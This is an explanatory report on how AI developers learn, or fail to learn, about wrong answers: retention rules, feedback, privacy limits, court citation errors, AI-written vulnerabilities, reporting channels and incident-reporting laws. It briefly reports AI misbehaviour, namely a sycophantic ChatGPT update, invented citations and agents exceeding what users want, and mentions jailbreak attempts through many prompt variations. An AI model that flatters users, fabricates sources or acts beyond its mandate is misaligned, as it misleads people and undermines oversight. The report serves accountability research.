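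A developer can also keep some data that contain no conversation. If a customer turns on metrics logging in Claude Code, Anthropic may keep usage statistics even under zero retention. Anthropic could then see that a bank's programmers used the agent more every month, but it could not check the agent's code for errors because it would not have the code.

Buying a model through a cloud company can also change who holds the records. Amazon processes the data on Amazon Bedrock, but its customers can also buy Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data. Two deployers could therefore use the same model through Amazon and have different companies holding their logs.

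### Longer retention for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on every platform, including for business customers who had zero retention with older models. It later applied the rule to the 5.1 and 5.2 versions, according to its *Covered Models*, whose latest additions date from 9 November.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect the pattern.

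The extra 30 days of data probably do little to help Anthropic find wrong answers. By default, nobody at the company can read the retained conversations, though a small group of reviewers can open one in some cases, such as when an automated system flags it for potential harm. A request for a tax deadline looks harmless, so nothing would flag it even if the answer was wrong.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models under this rule. On 19 August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage with the customer holding the encryption keys. According to OpenAI's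 *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more.

OpenAI has reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after notifying those customers in writing. It could then keep their content in encrypted logs that staff can't read unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it could instead let staff read content that its systems had flagged.

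Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated monitoring sends alerts directly to the customers. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

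Both systems look for misuse, and both companies also mention AI agents that go beyond what users want. Neither announcement describes a check for wrong answers. But a bank that uses Anthropic's system would hold a searchable store of recent questions and answers and could audit a random sample of them itself.

### How a thumbs-down opens a closed conversation

Feedback gives developers access to conversations that their privacy terms otherwise protect. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but its *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for feedback. When a user clicks either thumb, Anthropic stores the whole conversation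 for up to five years and may train on it.

Google's exception applies when a user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback. Google then collects context that includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with uploaded files and data from connected apps. Specially trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

Even when a user reports an error, developers may lack what they need to confirm it. Suppose a tenant connects Claude to his Google Drive, asks when his lease ends, and gives the wrong answer a thumbs-down. Anthropic's copy of the chat leaves out documents from connected services unless their text also appears in the chat, so an engineer might see the date Claude gave but not the lease.

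Errors discovered late cause a different problem, because Anthropic doesn't combine feedback with the user's other conversations. If the shop owner used Claude directly and wrote in a new chat in May that its March answer was wrong, a thumbs-down in that chat would send Anthropic her complaint without the answer. A Gemini user with "Keep activity" off has little time to report an error from the original chat, because Google normally deletes it after 72 hours.

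These rules affect which errors engineers can study. Suppose a model gives a million answers, each in a separate conversation, and 100,000 are wrong. Users notice 20,000 of the errors and give 2,000 of those answers a thumbs-down. They believe the other 980,000 answers are right and give 1% of them a thumbs-up, including 9,000 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. Nobody gives a correct answer a thumbs-down.

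If engineers can read only rated conversations, they have access to 2,800 errors. Users noticed 71% of those, compared with only 20% of all errors. An engineer who searched only the thumbs-down ratings would see no unnoticed errors.

The 800 wrong answers with a thumbs-up are therefore some of the best evidence a developer is allowed to see, and a developer that reads only complaints will miss them. They make up about 8% of the 9,800 answers that users approved, so an expert who checked 1,000 of those would find about 80 errors that nobody had noticed. The terms allow this check even for many users who have opted out of training. The approved answers aren't a random sample, since people who click thumbs-up may be unusually pleased, and Anthropic's study of harmful conversations found that users could rate misleading ones highly.

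Sensitive work probably produces fewer ratings. A doctor who notices that Claude has given the wrong dose may not want to send Anthropic a conversation about a patient. Anthropic also lets the owners of business accounts switch off the thumbs buttons for everybody in the organisation. Either of these lowers the reporting rate, *r*, even if the doctors notice every error.

### Errors in the conversations that developers can't read

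The conversations that privacy terms keep from developers probably differ from the ones developers can read. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists a version of ChatGPT for healthcare among the products whose data the company doesn't train on by default. Law firms and banks also tend to buy business products, and they have strong reasons to request zero retention. A developer that audits personal chats may see many recipes and essays but few of its customers' contracts and patient notes.

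In another invented example, a developer can audit 600,000 of its million conversations and finds errors in 5% of them. Privacy terms keep it from reading the other 400,000, and 15% of those contain errors. The true error rate is 9%, and 60,000 of the 90,000 conversations with errors are ones the developer can't check.

A law firm's error rate could also be lower than that of personal users, because the firm may write better instructions, give the model the right documents and have lawyers check the answers. The developer can't tell whether the rate is higher or lower without access to some of the closed conversations or reports from the customers who hold them. Research has the same gap. For example, OpenAI's large study of how people use ChatGPT excluded users who had opted out of training.

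The companies' terms don't include how many users opt out of training or what share of traffic runs under zero retention, so outsiders can't calculate how much usage the developers can't see.

OpenAI gives some API customers free use in exchange for sharing their traffic. Its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists allowances of up to a million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones. This suggests that OpenAI wants more of this data than customers would share without an incentive. But the offer probably appeals most to small projects, and organisations on Enterprise plans or with zero retention can't share their traffic this way, so the extra data may do little to correct the bias.

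### Summaries that nobody has to read in full

Developers can learn something from private conversations without showing them to staff. Anthropic's *Data Handling & Retention* lists a tool for this, Clio, as a way to analyse usage patterns while protecting users' data. In this kind of analysis, a model reads the conversations and writes short descriptions without personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and staff see the groups and their sizes. OpenAI used a related method in its ChatGPT study.

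Such tools can reveal errors that leave signs in the text. If the number of users arguing with a chatbot about tax deadlines triples in a week, staff can see the increase and test the model on tax deadlines without reading anyone's chats. A summary can also show that people have started using a general chatbot for something risky, such as calculating drug doses, so the developer knows where an audit is worthwhile.

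The tools are much less useful for finding undetected errors. Suppose 10,000 people ask when their sales tax is due and 300 get the wrong date. A summary such as "user asks about a sales tax deadline and receives a date" is accurate for all 10,000, so the group looks the same with 300 errors as with none.

A developer could ask the model to judge each answer as well as describe it. The model would then be an AI grader and, like other AI graders, would need an outside source to check answers against. Staff would find it harder to check its verdicts if they couldn't open the conversations. If the tool hid small groups to stop anyone from being identified, it would also hide rare errors.

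### The case for keeping conversations closed

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies give them unreleased financial results and source code. Not storing this content protects it from leaks, misuse by employees and court demands. OpenAI, for example, had to explain to its users what a court order meant for their data after The New York Times demanded access to chats.

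Many customers also have no choice about restricting access, because rules tightly limit who may see some of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which draws on work with more than 100 organisations, gives the examples of privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Customers wanted their own trained staff to do any human review of this material. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its solution well, but it changed course within three months, which suggests that the objections were serious.

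Developers might not find many more errors even if they could read the logs. A hospital that had to let a developer's engineers read its conversations might stop using the model or remove the details that make an error recognisable. People who expected someone to read their chats might also ask fewer of the questions where a wrong answer matters most.

The restrictions still make problems harder to investigate, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its privacy controls slowed an investigation in 2025. This is a good reason to develop better ways to report errors, but a weak reason to let engineers read every conversation, since most would contain no error.

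### How to report an error without sharing the log

The simplest way to report an error without sharing private data is to recreate it with invented details. The accounting firm could tell the developer, without mentioning the shop or its owner, that the model gave 31 January as the deadline for a quarter ending on 31 December, when the correct date was 30 January. An engineer can then ask the model the same question, confirm the mistake and add it to the tests for future models. This works less well if the error appears only with a 200-page contract that the customer can't share, because a shorter invented contract may not trigger it.

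A customer could also share counts. Suppose a law firm has its own lawyers check 500 randomly chosen answers, and they find 30 errors, 20 of them about filing deadlines. The firm could send the developer those numbers and the model version without sending any documents. The counts would include errors that the original users had missed. The developer would still have to trust the lawyers' judgement, and couldn't tell from the counts what caused the errors.

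Automated checks could do some of this work at a larger scale. OpenAI's new safety system already examines content in a customer's storage and sends back only a category and a severity. A similar system could compare tax dates with an official table and report how many were wrong. It would work better for deadlines and prices than for legal advice.

OpenAI already lets API customers share evaluations, which are sets of test questions with a way to score the answers. It runs shared evaluations for free up to seven times a week. A hospital could write an evaluation about invented patients, based on errors its doctors had found. But OpenAI doesn't let accounts with zero retention use any of its data-sharing options, even for test cases that contain no private information, so the hospital would have to use an account without zero retention or send its test cases some other way.

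## When an error is discovered later, does anyone trace it to the model?

A customer can recreate an error for the developer only if it knows which model made it. That is easy on the day of the answer, but many errors come to light weeks or months later, often when someone who never saw the chat reads the result. For the developer to learn from such a discovery, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody recognises that an AI model produced the wrong text or code.
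2. They identify the product and the model version.
3. They still have the prompt and the answer, or can get them.
4. They tell the deployer.
5. The deployer tells the developer.

In an invented example, 1,000 errors are discovered late. People recognise 80% of them as AI-made, identify the product and version for 30% of those, and still have the prompt for 50% of that smaller group. They report 20% of the errors for which they have all this information to deployers, who pass on 10% of the reports. The developer receives two or three usable reports (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.4). Even if deployers passed on every report, the developer would receive only 24.

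### Where the chain breaks

Copied text carries no record of where it came from. If an accountant pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a letter and the client later finds a mistake, the mistake looks like the accountant's own. Some errors, such as an invented quotation from a judge, reveal that a machine wrote the text, because people rarely invent quotations by accident. Other errors, such as a wrong date, are ones that people also make.

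A product's name often doesn't show which model it uses. The shop owner knows only that she asked the chatbot in her accounting program, and the software company may have changed models since then without telling her. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a fault requires knowing the model's name and version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Claude, for example, is available on its own website, through an API and inside products such as Cursor. Most of the reporting forms had a field only for the model's name. Users of online services often can't see the version, and once it changes, the old error may be impossible to reproduce.

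The prompt may be gone too. Developers usually delete API content within 30 days, and the person who discovers the error often isn't the one who typed the question.

People also keep quiet because they are embarrassed or afraid of punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes a Colorado lawyer who found an AI error in his case before a hearing, didn't alert the court and falsely blamed an intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him.

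A deployer may see no point in telling the developer about an error. The accounting firm can fix its own chatbot in an afternoon, which helps its customers sooner than writing to the developer would. A letter would also create a written record of the failure, which the firm may not want.

When an error is discovered, people may blame the user, name the product as the source, or correct the model. Only correcting the model stops it from giving someone else the same wrong answer.

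### Invented citations in court

Court cases are a good place to look for errors that were traced to a model, because a lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to check citations and a judge can demand an explanation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He did not order them to notify OpenAI.

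*Mata* is an early entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,184 by October.

Most entries don't identify the tool. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers in October 2025 and found a named tool in only 34 (30%). ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, products from the legal research service Westlaw in six, and Claude in five. A year later, Vaquill counted 587 such entries and found a named tool in 117 (20%). Of the others, 321 were marked "Implied" and 145 "Unidentified". The two counts selected cases slightly differently, so the share may not really have fallen.

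Even when a lawyer names the tool, it can be unclear which model produced the error. Court papers quoted in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* describe a New York lawyer who had used "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot". Copilot is a Microsoft product and Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, so his description points to three companies. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer listed several sources and the court did not determine which one had produced the errors. The database has no column for the model version or the prompt.

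Publicity alone could have led OpenAI to correct ChatGPT's tendency to invent cases, since the company can test for it without seeing a particular lawyer's prompt. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that legal hallucination rates are "not consistently decreasing across GPT models". This is better evidence than the growth of Charlotin's database, where American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. That growth could come from more lawyers using AI and more judges looking for invented cases. The paper's finding doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the problem, since an attempted fix can fail or help with only some kinds of question.

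### The lawyers who used their client's chatbot

In 2025, Claude made a citation error in a case where the lawyers were representing its developer, Anthropic. Music publishers were suing the company over its alleged use of song lyrics to train Claude. Fortune (2025) reported that Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, had given expert evidence in the case. Her evidence cited a real article in *The American Statistician* but gave a false title and the wrong authors.

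In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, told the court how this had happened. A colleague had found the article with a Google search, and she had given Claude the link and asked for a formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm's staff opened the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's point and corrected the citation's volume and page numbers, but didn't notice the wrong title and authors. They also missed wording errors in two more citations that they had formatted with Claude.

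The publishers' lawyers did notice, and they raised the false citation at a hearing on 13 May. Dukanovic objected that her firm could have corrected it if they had spoken up when they discovered it. But in a lawsuit, a side that finds its opponent's error may gain more by telling the judge first.

Dukanovic called it an honest mistake and apologised. Concord Music Group replied the next day, in *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), that Anthropic was trying to downplay false information generated by Claude. The two sides were arguing about the conduct of Anthropic and its lawyers, and neither needed to find out why Claude had got the title wrong.

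In this case, almost everything needed to trace the error to the model was available. Dukanovic knew which product she had used and what she had asked, she still had the article's link, and Anthropic heard about the error within days at the latest. An engineer could have repeated her request right away. But in her court filing, she described extra human review at the law firm as the remedy, and did not name the model version or mention any change to Claude. A court filing is an unlikely place to announce such a change, so Anthropic may have investigated privately, but whether it did isn't publicly known.

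### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report, dated 4 July 2025, for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments. It contained fabricated quotes attributed to a federal court judge and references to studies that didn't exist.

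Chris Rudge, an academic, spotted the errors, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported them in late August. Emails released by DEWR show that a journalist passed on an academic's concerns and that a senior official then asked Deloitte for a response by the end of the day. Another batch includes another press enquiry on 27 August about the report's court citations.

At that point outsiders could only guess that AI was responsible. In a corrected version dated 26 September, 12 weeks after the original, Deloitte confirmed that it had used AI. It disclosed a set of tools based on GPT-4o, which Accounting Times reported the department had licensed and hosted on its own Microsoft Azure cloud account. Rudge, quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025), said AI use was no longer just a "strong hypothesis" and called the disclosure a confession "buried in the methodology section".

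The disclosure named the model, which most court decisions don't do. But "GPT-4o" doesn't identify an exact version, since OpenAI updated the ChatGPT model of that name in April 2025. Deloitte also described the tools as a way to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps", which doesn't tell us which errors came from the model and which from Deloitte's staff.

News of the error would have had a long way to travel to reach OpenAI. Deloitte's staff used the tools, the department held the licence, Microsoft ran the cloud service and OpenAI had trained the model. If any prompts survived, they were probably on the department's account, so the department may have held the best evidence of what went wrong in the faulty report it had received.

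Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department on 14 October. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. It isn't publicly known whether anyone sent the false references to Microsoft or OpenAI.

### Security holes in AI-written code

The origins of software are better documented than those of a report. Most projects store every change with its author and date, and some coding agents add their own names to the record. Researchers at Georgia Tech use these records to trace security holes to AI tools.

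Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains how the lab's researchers trace security holes to AI coding tools. They collect public security advisories and look for the change that fixed each hole. They then use "git blame", a command that finds the change that last altered each line of code, to identify the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines. If that earlier change carries the signature of one of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author note or a bot's email address, an AI model examines whether the change caused the hole.

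For example, the AI agent program OpenClaw had a list of approved senders, but code attributed to Claude Code checked the list against a sender's display name as well as their fixed ID. Attackers could therefore get past the list by changing their display name to an approved ID.

Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* linked 78 vulnerabilities, 43 of which it rated high or critical, to eight AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The increase may reflect wider use of agents that sign their work, so it doesn't show that the code got worse.

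The total of 78 is probably much too low. The researchers scanned 46,831 advisories but found a traceable fix for only about 11,200 (24%). They also can't detect AI code without a signature, which includes anything a programmer copies from a chat window. The total probably also wrongly includes some cases, because the AI model that makes the final check can misjudge borderline ones.

Here the researchers name the product and the project's programmers repair the code, but neither step changes the model. The tracker lists tools but not model versions, and a tool such as Cursor can run models from several developers. A developer could still learn a lot from these cases, because it can see both the faulty code and the repair and could turn each pair into a test for its next model. The tracker doesn't record whether any developer has done so.

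This method also depends on somebody publishing an advisory. Nobody would publish one about the deadline function that is a day late every December, because its error is not a security flaw.

### Where people can report an error voluntarily

Someone who traces an error to a model still needs somewhere to report it. Only some channels accept reports of ordinary wrong answers, such as a mistaken tax deadline.

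| Channel | What it accepts | Does an ordinary wrong answer qualify? | Does the reporter hear back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Any answer the user can still open | Yes | Rarely in person |
| Support desk | Any problem a customer has | Yes | Usually, about the customer's own case |
| Public post | Anything | Yes | Only if the company chooses to reply |
| OpenAI's content form | Content that breaks its policies or falls short of expectations | Unclear | Unclear |
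| Bug bounty or security form | Mainly security vulnerabilities | Usually not | Usually, at least on whether the report qualifies |
| FLARE-AI | Almost any flaw in any AI system | Probably | Depends on who receives the report |

The last column is a rough guide to normal practice. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms' rules on anonymity, sharing and publication, but did not measure how often reporters got an answer.

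A client who finds a mistake in a letter their accountant wrote with an AI model has no feedback button for reporting it. Support staff will listen to the complaint, but they may treat the error as one customer's problem and close the ticket after an apology.

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the official reporting forms, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. People often post jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules, on social media instead. A public post can be quick, but a screenshot may leave out the model version or the earlier part of the conversation.

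Bug bounties pay people who find security holes. OpenAI takes such reports through Bugcrowd, and Anthropic has a security form on a similar service, HackerOne. Google runs its own programme and sends complaints about content elsewhere. These programmes are designed for faults that an attacker could exploit, so they normally don't cover a court case invented by a model. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports. Anthropic's security form is one of them, but a lawyer too embarrassed to give a name couldn't properly use it to report a false citation.

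Many companies that offer AI products have no such channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found 96 that published neither a disclosure policy nor an email address for security reports. Another seven, including Tripadvisor, explicitly refused reports about vulnerabilities in their AI. These companies may still have ordinary customer support, but a researcher who reports a fault that way depends on a support agent to recognise it and know whom to tell.

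Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to remove some of these obstacles. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, their 2025 proposal for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI, and takes a similarly broad view of what counts as a flaw. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next.

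Only six fields are required, but reporters can fill in up to 30, including the steps to reproduce the flaw and a session number that would help the developer find the log. They can then download the report or send it to several developers, public agencies and incident databases at once. One of those databases, the AI Incident Database, lists the Claude citation error as *Incident 1074*.

The reporter can write to the developer directly, so the report arrives even if the deployer doesn't pass it on. Sending one report to several developers also helps when their models share a fault, since there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The form has separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society, which suits errors like the wrong tax deadline, where a £100 fine matters little to one shop but adds up if 10,000 shops get the same answer.

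FLARE-AI can't restore a lost prompt or reveal which model was behind the accounting chatbot. Somebody also has to care enough to fill in the form. Security researchers do this for money, for reputation or out of professional habit, but the shop owner has little to gain once she has paid her fine. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

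### How often does anyone correct the model?

When someone discovers an error late, people usually blame the person who relied on the AI. That is often fair, because professionals are responsible for what they sign. *The New York Times* corrected an article in 2026 after AI turned a summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views into a quotation. In the correction, reproduced by Willison (2026), the newspaper faulted the reporter for not checking what "the A.I. tool" had returned, and did not name the tool.

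Courts also put penalizing lawyers ahead of identifying the tool. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a financial penalty or fee award and 117 with a named tool. The largest sum was $110,204. Penalties that large give lawyers a strong reason to check their citations, but also a reason to hide where a bad one came from.

Judges have begun to counter this by treating honesty as a reason for a lighter penalty. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court held in June 2026 that a lawyer who learns of such an error must immediately alert the court and the other side and "disclose its source". If lawyers comply, more decisions should name the product, but lawyers still don't have to tell the developer.

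There is no public evidence in any of the four cases that the discovery led a developer to correct its model. The clearest correction after public complaints is still OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic ChatGPT update in April 2025. Little tracing was needed then, because users were complaining about a product they were using at the time, its maker was also the model's developer, and the faulty version was still running.

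Corrections are probably more common than the public record suggests. Developers seldom announce which complaint led to which change, and an engineer at Anthropic could have added Dukanovic's request to a test without telling anyone. A newer model may also stop making a mistake for unrelated reasons, such as searching the web before answering, so the person who reported the error couldn't tell whether their report led to the fix.

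Late discoveries of ordinary errors probably seldom lead to a correction. Developers can work on invented citations without tracing any single one, because the whole industry knows about them, but they may never hear of a mistake about one country's tax deadlines unless somebody traces it to the model.

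## Who is obliged to report an AI error to its developer?

Hardly anyone has a legal duty to tell a developer about an ordinary wrong answer. New laws in the EU, California and New York require companies to report some AI failures, mainly those that cause severe harm, and most of the reports go to a government office. Lawsuits and privacy complaints can alert a developer to smaller errors if someone notices them and thinks them worth pursuing.

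| Law | Who must report | To whom | What | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, use of high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | The system's provider, then the authorities | Serious incidents it has identified | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, sale of high-risk systems | The system's provider | National authorities | Serious incidents | In practice, the same dates |
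| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most capable) models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new state office | Critical safety incidents | January 2027 |

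### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education or policing, or because it is a safety part of a product such as a lift. A chatbot that answers a shop owner's questions about tax deadlines probably fits neither category, so these rules wouldn't apply if it gave her the wrong date.

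Suppose instead that an employer screens job applications with a program that a software company built on another company's model. Under the Act, the software company is the program's provider and the employer is its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

Under Article 26, the employer must monitor the program and, if it identifies a serious incident, immediately tell the provider, then inform the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's duty to report.

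The employer must also keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. Developers usually keep API content for a much shorter time. The six-month rule would preserve the evidence of an error that surfaces after two months, but not of one that surfaces after two years.

Under Article 73, the provider must then report to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. But none of these articles requires the provider to tell the company that trained the model, though it may do so if it can't fix the fault alone.

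Article 72 comes closest to a duty to look for errors that nobody has noticed. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout the systems' lifetime, even if no incident has occurred. It is unclear how much they will learn from deployers, because the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans.

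Most of this is not yet in force. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the article will probably produce few reports until they take effect.

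### Would an unnoticed wrong answer count?

Late discovery doesn't rule out a report under Article 73, because the time limits start when a company becomes aware of the incident. The harm is usually the obstacle. A serious incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
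- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications as possible incidents. Its first example of indirect harm is an AI system that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Article 73 seems to be meant for undetected errors like this that later injure someone, but the example would often fall outside it. Tools that read scans are normally medical devices, and under Article 73 the makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report injuries under separate rules for medical devices.

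Another example in the draft is a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags someone as unreliable, so a lender refuses them a loan. But the draft requires breaches of fundamental rights to be reported only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A system that rejected everyone from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but one mistaken refusal probably wouldn't. The job-screening program could likewise misread one applicant's degree without anyone having to report it.

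A tax penalty wouldn't qualify either, even if the accounting chatbot were high-risk. Under the draft, damage to property is serious when the owner can no longer use it for its purpose, and a penalty doesn't damage any property. The final version could differ. The Commission had not published it when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its summary.

The Commission defends a high threshold by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is reasonable for a regulator, which could do little with thousands of reports of wrong dates. A developer could use those reports, but the Act doesn't require anyone to send them.

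### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. This duty applies from 2 August 2025, and the model's developer must report even when the harm occurred in another company's product.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. Its signatories must monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and companies that build on their models a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The accounting firm would then have a way to report the error, but would not be required to.

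The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of reliability among the possible sources of systemic risk. Developers therefore have a reason to study wrong answers, but they have to report one only if it led to serious harm. They must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep their records for at least five years.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal ones. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans and could quickly restore an older model, as it did after the sycophantic ChatGPT update.

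Companies that build on a model can also complain about its developer through a form in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The accounting firm could use the form to allege that the developer had withheld required documentation or failed to report a serious incident, but not to report that the model had given a wrong date.

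### California and New York

California's threshold is much higher. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A wrong deadline that cost each business $100 would have to affect ten million businesses to cause that much damage. Even then it probably wouldn't count, because the law covers only specific types of catastrophe (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*).

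Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Other developers may learn little from these reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that the copies sent to lawmakers may leave out whatever a company considers a trade secret. Starting in 2027, the state will publish its own report on the incidents.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to the governor's signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer's report may describe the limits of its knowledge when another company has modified the model. This concession makes sense because the developer may have no access to the other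 company's records.

Both states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but nobody outside the developer has to, and the developer can't report an incident it hasn't heard about.

### How a lawsuit can reach the developer

A claim for damages can alert a developer to an error when a complaint would not. If a customer sues the deployer, the deployer's lawyers or insurers look for someone to share the cost, which gives them a reason to find out which model made the error.

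The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make this easier. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the maker was careless. They can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so someone injured by a health app might be able to sue the developer of its model.

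Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It is less clear how courts will treat a developer that had already deleted the conversation under its normal 30-day rule.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the shop owner couldn't use it to recover her fine. She might still be able to sue the accounting firm for negligence or breach of contract, but few people would go to court over £100.

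A customer in Canada did go to court over a similar amount. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, and he learned of the mistake only when the airline refused the refund. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the error and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. But the case was between a customer and a deployer, and the tribunal did not need to ask who had made the software.

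American claims against developers have mostly concerned defamation. In one case, a journalist got an answer from ChatGPT that falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. His claim was weak partly because the journalist had noticed the error, having doubted the answer and checked it. The journalist published nothing, and the court found that Walters had suffered no harm.

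Robby Starbuck, an American activist, had more success with Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. He sued in April 2025, and Meta settled in August, with Starbuck agreeing to advise it on political bias in its AI. Meta learned of the error, but Starbuck was a public figure who had found out about the false claim, whereas most people never see the answers other users get about them.

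### Complaints about inaccurate personal data

European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for wrong data about themselves to be corrected. This applies even when the error isn't seriously harmful, such as a wrong date of birth. People can send the request straight to the developer.

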